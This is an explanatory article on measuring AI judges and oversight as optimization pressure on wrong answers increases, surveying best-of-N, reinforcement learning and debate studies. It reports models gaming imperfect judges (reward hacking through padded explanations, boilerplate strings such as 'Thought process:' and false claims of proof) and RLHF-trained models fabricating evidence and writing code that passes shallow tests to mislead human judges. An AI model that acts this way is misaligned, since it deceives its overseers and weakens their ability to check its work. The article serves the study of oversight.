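# Reporting judge accuracy as a function of optimization pressure on deceptive answers

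## Judges, wrong answers and optimization pressure

In research on AI oversight, a *judge* is the person or model that accepts or rejects an answer without seeing the correct one, and a *prover* is the model that writes the answer and any support for it. Researchers test a judge by counting its verdicts on answers they already know to be right or wrong. The result depends heavily on where the wrong answers came from. A judge that rejects most of a prover's ordinary mistakes may accept many more wrong answers once somebody has worked to make them convincing. *Optimization pressure* is the effort, in some stated unit, that goes into making wrong answers acceptable to the judge. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how performance changes with this effort, so some researchers measure a judge's performance as a function of optimization pressure.

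The judge in these experiments is usually weaker than the prover, because no stronger judge may be available. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. Developers already train models on human feedback, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that this feedback has to stay accurate even as models reach and pass expert level. Ordinary users face a version of the same problem when a model gives them an argument they could not have produced, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) start from this case in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. The hope in all these cases is that checking an answer is easier than finding it.

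Experimenters can only score a judge on questions whose answers they know, so they weaken the judge artificially. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges about science-fiction stories that only the provers could read. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used judge models with as little as a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and also human contractors with 45 seconds per solution. These setups stand in for the gap between a future system and its supervisors, though withholding a story probably doesn't simulate a lack of ability well.

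### The form in which an answer arrives

An *output format* is the form in which the judge receives an answer. In one problem, a shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25%, then raises the new price by 25%, and the prover must give the final price. The correct answer is $75, but the prover answers $80.

| Output format | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | $80. |
| Worked steps | A quarter of $80 is $20, so the sale price is $60. The 25% rise puts the $20 back, so the coat costs $80. |
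| Answer with a critique | The answer $80, then: "The rise applies to $60, so it adds $15. The coat costs $75." |

With the bare answer, the judge has to redo the sum or trust its intuition that the cut and the rise cancel. The worked steps contain a specific false line that a careful judge can ​catch, but they can also persuade a careless one. With the critique, the judge only has to work out a quarter of $60, but a critic can also attack a correct answer.

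In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), model critics caught many more deliberately inserted programming bugs than human annotators did. Formats other than critique use quotations, and Khan and colleagues used a tool in their experiments to check these against the source text. In *consultancy*, one model argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. *Debate* adds a second model that argues against the first before the judge decides.

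### Counting verdicts

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, so the two always add up to one. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that it accepts. (Papers about flagging errors often use "false positive" the other way round, for a correct item that the checker flags, so it is worth looking at the definition before comparing numbers.)

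A high catch rate proves little by itself, because a judge that rejects every answer catches every wrong one. Some real judges catch most errors but also reject many correct answers. One of the judges in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) caught 87.1% of planted errors but also flagged 53.3% of the clean items. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a model for scoring mathematics that accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones.

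Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, counts both kinds of mistake. On an even mix of correct and wrong answers, it is the average of the true-positive rate and the catch rate. The reject-everything judge scores 50%, the same as random guessing, and the strict mathematics scorer would get about 79%. Many consultancy experiments use this mix by having the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half.

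A judge's overall accuracy can stay the same while it accepts more wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and catches 90% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 85% on an equal mix of the two. The prover then learns to write more persuasively, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers but catches only 75% of wrong ones. Accuracy is still 85%, although two and a half times as many wrong answers get through. Even when accuracy does fall, it can understate the damage. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its own answers to school mathematics problems. The judge's true-positive rate stayed near 96%, while its false-positive rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%. On an equal mix, accuracy would drop from about 66% to 53%, while the share of wrong answers caught fell from 35% to 9%.

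Accuracy can be more misleading with other mixes of right and wrong answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that believes whatever the model chooses to say. In the paper's tests, a 2024 model chose the correct side of school mathematics questions more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate with a catch rate of zero. When errors are rare, most alarms can be false. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, one checker caught 37% of planted errors and flagged 5% of correct results on a test where half the items were wrong. At those rates, if only 1% of 10,000 calculations were wrong, the checker would raise 37 real alarms and 495 false ones.

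Two summary measures are common in this literature. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it measures how well a judge's scores rank answers regardless of the acceptance cut-off. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdicts and the truth. It stays near zero for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, even when the mix of correct and wrong answers is so uneven that accuracy looks high. Neither measure replaces reporting both the catch rate and the true-positive rate.

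### Where the wrong answers come from

The easiest wrong answers to collect are the prover's *natural mistakes*, the ones it makes while trying to be right. These get harder to catch as provers improve, even when no one is trying to fool the judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) attributes this to weak models contradicting themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge whose catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the prover got stronger. A catch rate on natural mistakes therefore applies only to a particular judge and prover, and has to be measured again when the prover is replaced.

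*Planted errors* are mistakes that an experimenter inserts into correct work. They are convenient because the experimenter knows where each one is and can choose how many to make, but they may not resemble real mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, lists this as its most important limitation. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rate should be measured on the generator's own errors, since a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the generator's.

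The third source is *answers optimized for acceptance*, which come from selecting or training for the judge's approval, even if nobody intends to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards outputs people would be likely to approve. Human judges then assessed answers from before and after training. On reading questions, the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59.0% to 34.9% with one reward and from 53.3% to 29.8% with another; on programming it fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. The researchers compared only questions that the model got wrong both times, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the drop. The judges put in at least as much effort on the later answers, so laziness cannot explain it either.

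The trained models had learned to fabricate more convincing evidence and to write wrong programs that still passed the few tests a judge was likely to try. A detector that reads a model's internal activations also did little better than guessing on these programs, although it had been nearly perfect on programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Three ways to apply pressure

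*Best-of-N* is the simplest way to apply optimization pressure. The prover draws N answers to a question, and the experimenter keeps the one that the judge, or a stand-in for the judge, scores highest. The prover doesn't change, and N measures the pressure applied. Zhou did this with programming problems, letting the judge choose among up to 16 candidates. The gap between how often the judge approved the chosen program and how often it worked grew from 20 percentage points with one candidate to about 59 with 16. The share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

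In *reinforcement learning* (RL) against a judge's verdict, the prover's weights change. The prover answers a batch of questions, the judge's verdicts become rewards, and an update, called an RL step, makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A trick that works on one question can therefore spread to all the others, which never happens in best-of-N. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran 300 steps of 256 answers each, with the judge as the only source of reward. Experimenters can also reward error directly, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they trained a "sneaky" prover to be both wrong and convincing. Training can also leave the judge out. Wen and colleagues trained against automatic substitutes for human approval, and the answers still fooled the real people.

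In *human red-teaming*, people look for wrong answers that the judge accepts, study the ones it rejects, and rewrite them. The optimization pressure is usually measured in hours. A person can guess at a judge's weakness after a few failures, whereas blind sampling would need luck to find it. But skill varies so much that ten hours from one team may achieve as much as a hundred from another. People can mislead a judge with simple methods. Zhang and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

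### The simplest case

Best-of-N has a version that needs only one number. Suppose that every answer the prover draws is wrong, and that the judge accepts each with probability *f*, independently of the others. The prover submits an answer that the judge accepts, if it finds one. The judge then catches the attempt only by rejecting all N answers:

catch rate after N tries = (1 − *f*)^N

When *f* is 1%, the judge has a 99% chance of catching a single attempt. Over 100 attempts, its chance of catching them all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

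| Tries (N) | Catch rate, *f* = 1% | Catch rate, *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The judge is the same in the top and bottom rows. It still rejects 99 wrong answers in 100 (or 999 in 1,000), but the prover can discard the rejected ones. If the judge's false-positive rate were a tenth as high, the prover would need about ten times as many tries to get a wrong answer accepted. That is useful, but it offers little protection when the prover can easily make that many tries.

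*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) includes the same expression in a more general formula for provers that are sometimes right. For such provers, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a question needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Suppose the judge with a 1% false-positive rate also accepts every correct answer. About 1% of the answers it accepts are wrong if the prover is right half the time, and about half are wrong if the prover is right once in a hundred tries.

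The calculation's weak point is its assumption of independence. Some questions make it much easier to fool a judge than others, so the curve departs from the simple formula. More checking may help less than hoped, because judges are fooled by many of the same answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. The formula also doesn't cover RL or red-teaming, where the prover or the attacker learns from each rejection and *f* itself rises.

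### Four views on what to report

One view is that a figure taken before any optimization can be enough if it combines the judge's error rates with how often the starting prover produces answers that exploit them, as Lyu and colleagues do. Another is that a judge's accuracy should be reported as a whole curve against optimization pressure, like the one Khan and colleagues plotted for best-of-N. A third is that the useful number is how much optimization it takes to fool the judge, which Kirchner and colleagues measured as the number of RL steps before a prover found an exploit. The most demanding view is that only a bound that holds whatever the prover does is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove such a bound on the chance that a false claim ever gets through (soundness), along with a separate guarantee for true claims from an honest prover (completeness).

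## The view that a judge can be assessed before any optimization

Someone about to train a prover against a judge wants to know beforehand whether the judge will stay accurate. Measuring the accuracy curve requires running the optimization, so the curve comes too late to help them decide whether to use that judge. An audit requires only a sample of answers. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 answers for each audit of a prover, about 5% of what the prover would write during one training run. Laboratories can also compare judges on a shared set of answers, whereas two training runs seldom have the same prover, questions and settings.

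The simplest measure available before optimization is the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers. A more demanding audit checks the judge and prover together for wrong answers that the prover already tends to write and the judge tends to accept. The evidence for the joint audit is much better, though it holds only under certain conditions.

### Plain accuracy

The best case for plain accuracy comes from benchmarks for reward models, which give each answer a score and often act as judges in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on the same 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with how well the same models did at best-of-N selection. The correlation was less dependable for RL, where training with a high-scoring reward model could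 still produce a poor prover if the two came from different base models.

Large differences in accuracy do seem to matter in RL. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges that marked medical and science answers against lists of criteria. One agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, and the prover learned to exploit it. That judge's scores diverged from the panel's, and the prover's quality peaked at step 200. The other judge agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts, and its scores stayed close to the panel's throughout. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar split in other work, where judges with at most 81% accuracy made a prover worse and judges with at least 92% improved it. But they also cite a checklist judge that scored below specialized reward models on a benchmark and still trained better provers than they did.

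Accuracy can also measure the wrong skill. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But picking the answer it scored highest for each prompt captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick.

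The gap arises because some prompts get good answers from everyone and others get poor ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge can score well overall by noticing which prompts got poor answers, but best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so it tied 67% of the pairs it had to separate. Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties them all, selection is random and yields 0.74 on average.

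The choice of test answers can hide the problem. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

This is weaker evidence against plain figures than it may look. Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts, and the overall correlation ranked them in exactly the order of how much improvement they captured, from 18.6% to 69.4%. The trouble comes in carrying a number from one set of answers to another. GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.56 on the shared set and captured 43.6% of the possible improvement. In a pilot where all four answers came from one model, as they usually do in best-of-N, its correlation was higher, at 0.70, and it captured 2.2%. (The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure means little.)

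Landesberg's remedy still measures the judge before training, by testing it on similar answers to the same prompt and reporting how much of the possible improvement it captures. However, nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the judge, and choosing among four answers is very light optimization pressure. The experiments show that an overall correlation can mislead even under these conditions.

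### Testing the judge on chosen mistakes

A better audit would test the judge on the kinds of mistake that training might reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could check such an audit exactly. An access-control program allows or blocks a request based on ten inputs, and the prover, a model with 4 billion parameters, must explain the decision by citing the inputs that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of inputs, so a computer can check them all to find which inputs a decision depended on. An explanation gets a high true score if it cites those inputs and no others.

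The researchers then made seven kinds of flawed checker and measured two properties of each before training. The first was *selection error*, the chance that the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher. The second was whether the checker was optimistic, meaning that it scored explanations too high on average, or pessimistic. The test explanations came from a script, so these measurements needed no prover. The researchers then trained the same prover, which began with a true score of 0.731, against each checker for 150 steps.

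| Checker | Selection error | True score after training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Prover improved |
| Asks whether the cited inputs suffice to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Exploited |
| Asks whether the relevant inputs are cited, and ignores extras | 0.132 | 0.692 | Exploited |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 | Prover stopped learning |
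| Misreads each input 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Learning signal diluted |
| Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Cannot tell some similar inputs apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | No measurable harm |

(Two scores in a cell come from two runs. The researchers measured the language model's selection error on the training tasks and the others on a separate test set.)

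The prover exploited two of the optimistic checkers by padding its answers. Late in training it would cite eight inputs when three were enough, and neither checker penalized the extra five. The checker that looked only at the verdict also gave inflated scores, but it failed differently. Almost every answer contained the right word, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the prover learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

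Selection error alone would not distinguish these cases. The optimistic checker, which ignored extras, and the noisy checker, which misread 15% of inputs, had nearly the same selection error, and true scores ended up about equally low. But the optimistic checker reported 0.974 at the end, while the noisy checker reported about 0.5 or less, so a developer watching the noisy run would see that something was wrong.

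The language-model judge is the encouraging case. It overrated the prover's explanations at the start, and the researchers informally expected the prover to exploit it. The audit found a modest selection error and slight pessimism, which suggested that the prover would not. The prover finished at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 with the exact reward. However, this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which inputs an explanation cited so that a program could compute the reward. That is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar argument is sound.

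The audit predicted the type of failure better than its severity. When the researchers rebuilt the experiment in different software, the checker that required only sufficient inputs lowered the true score in all ten runs, by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The loss also depended on the prover's ability. One model lost almost nothing against this checker when it started at 0.672, but lost 0.087 after further preparation had raised its starting score to 0.764. The checker was the same both times, so an audit of the checker alone could not have predicted this difference.

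### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues bring the prover in with one multiplication. RL can only strengthen a bad habit if the prover sometimes shows it and the judge sometimes rewards it. A judge might accept a nonsense string every time, but a prover that never writes the string will never find out. They define the *exposure* of a pattern as

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

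Propensity is the share of the starting prover's answers that show the pattern, and the false-positive rate here is the share of wrong answers with that pattern that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of such answers the judge accepts per step at the start of training.

Similar ideas appear elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi describe earlier experiments with planted flaws, in which the damage tracked a trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave. Zhou ranks settings by a coarser product, the judge's overall false-positive rate multiplied by the share of answers that are wrong.

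The 14 families of patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiment are crude. They include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and bare assertions that the answer is correct. The seven judges were language models checking integer answers to mathematics problems. They were given the correct answer, which makes judging much easier and their errors rather striking. Six of the judges scored between 93% and 99% on the prover's ordinary answers, weighting correct and wrong ones equally, yet one of those six accepted "{" on 63% of problems.

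On its own, the prover wrote these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore trained it to write them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the prover, so that a string a judge readily accepts was rare in one version and common in another. This let them separate the effect of propensity from that of the false-positive rate.

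Then they ran RL with GRPO, a common method that credits each answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. Of the 36 main runs, 12 had an exploited pattern.

| Figure taken before training | Runs where it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
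|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate on the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Prover's propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot name one | 0.379 |

AUROC, also called AUC, shows here how well a metric ranks the patterns that the prover went on to exploit above the rest, over the 24 runs with the four main judges. Guessing would score 0.5, and the judge's ordinary accuracy scored below that. In one pair of judges, for example, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard questions, and the other in only one. This happened because the more accurate judge was much more likely to accept "{" and "Thought process:".

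Exposure leads the false-positive rate by only 0.037. Many of the patterns were almost never accepted by a judge, and any score that includes the false-positive rate will rank those at the bottom. Exposure is clearly better at identifying which loophole opens first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the pattern that opened first had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Exposure also predicts the *onset*, the step at which exploitation first passes the threshold. If a pattern takes hold after a roughly fixed number of accepted answers, then doubling the exposure should halve the wait. Across the 12 first exploits, onset fell almost exactly as one over exposure (the fitted exponent was −1.03):

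onset in steps ≈ 280 / exposure<sup>1.03</sup>

The "fixed number" is only approximate, since exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 accepted answers before onset. The formula still predicted onset well. The researchers recorded predictions for ten further runs before training, and the formula's 90% range contained the onset in all nine runs where the pattern predicted from exposure was the right one.

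### One run worked through

One of these ten runs had two seeded patterns. In the first, the writer boasts that their advanced algorithms have confirmed the answer. In the second, the writer claims that theorems prove the answer correct but applies none. Each step used 256 answers.

| | Boast | Empty proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting prover's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
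| Exposure | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 |

An audit of the judge alone would flag the empty proof, which the judge accepts nine times in ten. But the prover writes the boast so much more often that it gets more than twice as many rewards from the boast as from the empty proof. The formula gives an onset of about step 82 for the boast, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. The prover began exploiting the boast at step 60 and never switched to the empty proof.

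Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six two-pattern runs. In the other four runs, the researchers had blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had prevailed in the original run, it delayed the first exploit by only 10 or 20 steps.

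### Where exposure stops working

Exposure describes the prover before training, and training changes it. The researchers repeated the run above with a different random seed, and the boast again came first, at step 50. The empty proof had an exposure of only 0.89, so by the formula its onset would fall around step 317, after the end of the run. Its actual onset was at step 70, and by step 300 it had displaced the boast.

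The takeover happened because GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers, so either pattern did far better than average. Once boasts filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate moved towards their own 61%, and only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still gain. In all six runs with a second exploit, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. Exposure is therefore a poor guide to how far the catch rate will fall, though it gives a good idea of when the fall begins. The judge would catch about 39% of answers if all of them were boasts, but only about 10% if all were empty proofs.

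The questions matter as well. Every exploit in the main runs occurred on hard questions, which the original prover had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy questions, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 went nowhere, although an exposure of about 2 was often enough on hard ones. An accepted trick on a hard question may be the only accepted answer in its group, and GRPO gives it a lot of credit. On an easy question it sits among correct answers that earn the same reward. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share *q* of answers, each accepted one gets credit of

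√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

This comes to about 1.8 when *q* is 21% and 0.7 when *q* is 64%, which are typical rates for the hard and easy questions. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score, which replaces the false-positive rate with the amount by which it exceeds the judge's general acceptance rate:

propensity × (false-positive rate − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Its AUROC was 0.993, mostly because it ranked the harmless patterns on easy questions lower. It should probably be the default for anyone using GRPO, though it did no better than exposure at identifying the first exploit.

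The audit also requires someone to list the patterns first, which is a harder problem to fix. Lyu and colleagues knew all 14, had a detector for each and had put them into the prover themselves. Without seeding, no pattern had an exposure above 0.03, and nothing happened in 300 steps. The low exposures predicted this correctly, but they are not very informative about what a larger prover would find in a longer run. The access-control audit had the same advantage, since its test explanations already included padded ones. Counting how often a prover fabricates plausible evidence, as Wen and colleagues' models learned to do with human judges, would be much harder than counting how often it writes "{". An audit that finds no exposed pattern therefore rules out only the flaws on its list.

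The training settings also affect onset, and Lyu and colleagues kept theirs almost unchanged between runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) varied these settings over 325 runs on programming problems whose automatic grading had two known loopholes. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half the answers exploited a loophole. A prover that cheated more often at the start sometimes reached onset later. Even with the same starting prover, onset depended on the order of the questions, the learning rate and the number of answers per question, and it varied between repeats of the same run. Ordering the questions from easy to hard made cheating worse.

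This means that an exposure that is safe under one set of settings may not be safe under another. It doesn't contradict the exposure results, which mostly compare patterns within one run, where the settings are the same for all of them. Deng and colleagues address the problem with a simulator that tracks, for each question, the chances of a correct answer, a cheating one and anything else, and learns from real runs how training shifts them. They fitted it on ten runs with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict runs with a model of 4 billion. Its error on the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They also used it to find an order for the same questions that let training go on almost twice as long before cheating took over. Ten small runs add little expense for a developer choosing between costly ones, but the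 forecast then depends on some optimization having already taken place.

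## The view that accuracy should be reported as a curve

Every accuracy figure is measured on answers that have been optimized to some degree, and the people who publish the figure often don't report how much. Even a test that takes one answer per question from a commercial chatbot usually involves some optimization pressure, because the developer has already trained the chatbot on human approval. That training probably makes its mistakes more convincing than an untrained model's.

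The argument for reporting a curve is that users rarely apply the same optimization pressure that the judge was tested under. A developer may train a prover against the judge, or draw 50 answers to a question where the test drew one. They need to know how accuracy changes as the pressure increases, which a single measurement can't show. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges for AI research agents, found that judges were worse at picking verified work from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time. Some of that drop is expected because the judge has to get more comparisons right. If it wins each comparison 90% of the time, independently, it will win five in a row only 59% of the time. The pairwise figure, though correct, would therefore overstate the judge's accuracy for someone who plans to use it for best-of-N.

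### Consultancy and debate under best-of-N

Khan and colleagues set the pattern for judges that read arguments, as Gao and colleagues had for reward models. Their questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, and were about stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). They kept only questions that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time, and that fewer than half answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the provers could read the story, so the judge relied on their arguments and on quotations that a program had checked word for word.

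In consultancy, the consultant wrote N versions of its argument for the assigned answer. A *preference model*, which scores competing texts, read each version without the story and with nearly the same instructions as the judge. Its score was the probability it gave to the consultant's answer, and the judge received the highest-scoring version. The judge asked a question, the consultant wrote N replies, and so on for three rounds. Nothing in this process depends on which answer is correct. As usual in consultancy, half of the arguments were for wrong answers.

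Judge accuracy fell as N rose. Selection made the consultants with wrong answers more persuasive relative to those with correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models, after training on human approval, already argued well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so the extra samples mostly gave the wrong side a chance to find better tactics. The paper gives this curve only as a plot, without the value at each N. The figures that it does print are for best-of-16:

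| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

(A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.)

An accuracy of 54% sounds like a judge that is guessing, but this judge's errors were very one-sided. When half of the consultants argue for the correct answer, accuracy and the *agreement rate*, the share of consultants that the judge agrees with, are enough to recover the catch rate:

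catch rate = accuracy − agreement rate + ½

true-positive rate = accuracy + agreement rate − ½

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the judge in this experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If the 54% accuracy applies to the same consultants, the judge accepted at least 94% of correct answers and rejected at most 14% of wrong ones.

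The consultancy curve has two weaknesses. GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged them, so the fall in accuracy could partly reflect quirks of that model. The researchers also raised the consultants' temperature, which controls how varied a model's samples are, from 0.4 at N = 1 to 0.8 at every higher N. The first step of the curve therefore combines the effects of more selection and more varied arguments.

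The human results suggest that the problem isn't limited to GPT-4-Turbo, because people took no part in the selection. They gave the wrong verdict in 22% of consultancies, compared with 12% of debates. In about three quarters of those consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. With less persuasive consultants, human accuracy also depended less on whether the consultant was assigned the correct answer. But those consultants were different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing N for a single prover.

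For debate, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection or revision. They rated each debater's persuasiveness with Elo, the scoring system from chess, and then had each one debate a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The same was true of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged the same debates but had not selected any of the arguments.

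The debate trend contrasts strikingly with the consultancy trend, although the two have different horizontal axes. Persuasiveness depended most on which language model was debating, so much of the debate trend reflects the difference between weak and strong models. Both debaters also received the same amount of optimization, so each wrong argument met a better opponent as the pressure grew, which would not happen if an attacker optimized only the wrong side.

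### Flat accuracy and a falling catch rate

Arnesen and colleagues used training instead of selection, teaching a small model, Llama 3 8B, to persuade a judge on the same kind of reading questions. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed 72% of the time even with consultants that had no consultancy training, so the researchers first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts to make it less agreeable. They then used 433 questions to test versions of the Llama model from different stages of training.

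With the better judge, the downward trend in consultancy accuracy disappeared. Accuracy averaged 68% across the stages and had no clear relationship with the consultants' skill. This might suggest that the original fall came mostly from an over-trusting judge, and that fine-tuning had solved the problem. But the agreement rate still rose during training, from 36% to about 50%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a different picture:

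| Consultant | Accuracy | Agreement rate | True-positive rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before persuasion training | 68% | 36% | 54% | 82% |
| After persuasion training | 68% | 50% | 68% | 68% |

The judge's false-positive rate rose from 18% to 32%, but the change doesn't show in accuracy because the judge also accepted more correct answers. The calculation uses the average accuracy for both rows, so the figures are approximate.

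Later work also weakened the debate result. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, training debaters raised judge accuracy by only 4 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters helped the judge less than earlier studies had suggested, and *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* found no gain in accuracy from more persuasive debaters. The rising curve seems to depend a lot on the task, and perhaps on whether debaters can quote from a text the judge can't see.

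### Human judges before and after training

The before-and-after comparison by Wen and colleagues is effectively a two-point curve for human judges. The reading questions again came from QuALITY, but this time the 35 judges could look at the text and had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The 10 programming judges had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had written the answer.

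The training rewards approximated these people's judgments. One reward model for the reading task was based on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers watched how people checked code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people and 0.49 for actual correctness.

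| Task and reward | Rise in false-positive rate (percentage points) | Error rate on all answers | Rise in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human verdicts | 24.1 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 23.5 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 18.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the Chatbot Arena row, the false-positive rate rose by 23.5 points but the overall error rate rose by only 7.4, so reporting only the overall error rate would have hidden most of the increase in false positives.

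The rises are large despite the small sample. The researchers aimed for 200 examples per task, half where both versions of the model were right and half where both were wrong. That leaves about 100 wrong answers per task, which gives each false-positive rate a margin of error of roughly 9 or 10 points. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of judges in the three settings, so a few gullible judges don't explain the effect.

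A control experiment trained the models on actual correctness instead of a stand-in for approval. On a subset of 160 questions, the models were correct more often after this training, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. So whether RL produces misleading answers depends partly on the reward.

The reading experiment's training setup limits how far its result generalizes. The paper lists the question, the answer options and the argument as training inputs, but not the story. A reward model with only those inputs cannot distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so it would not penalize the prover for fabricating evidence. Training with a reward that checked quotations against the story might produce a smaller rise.

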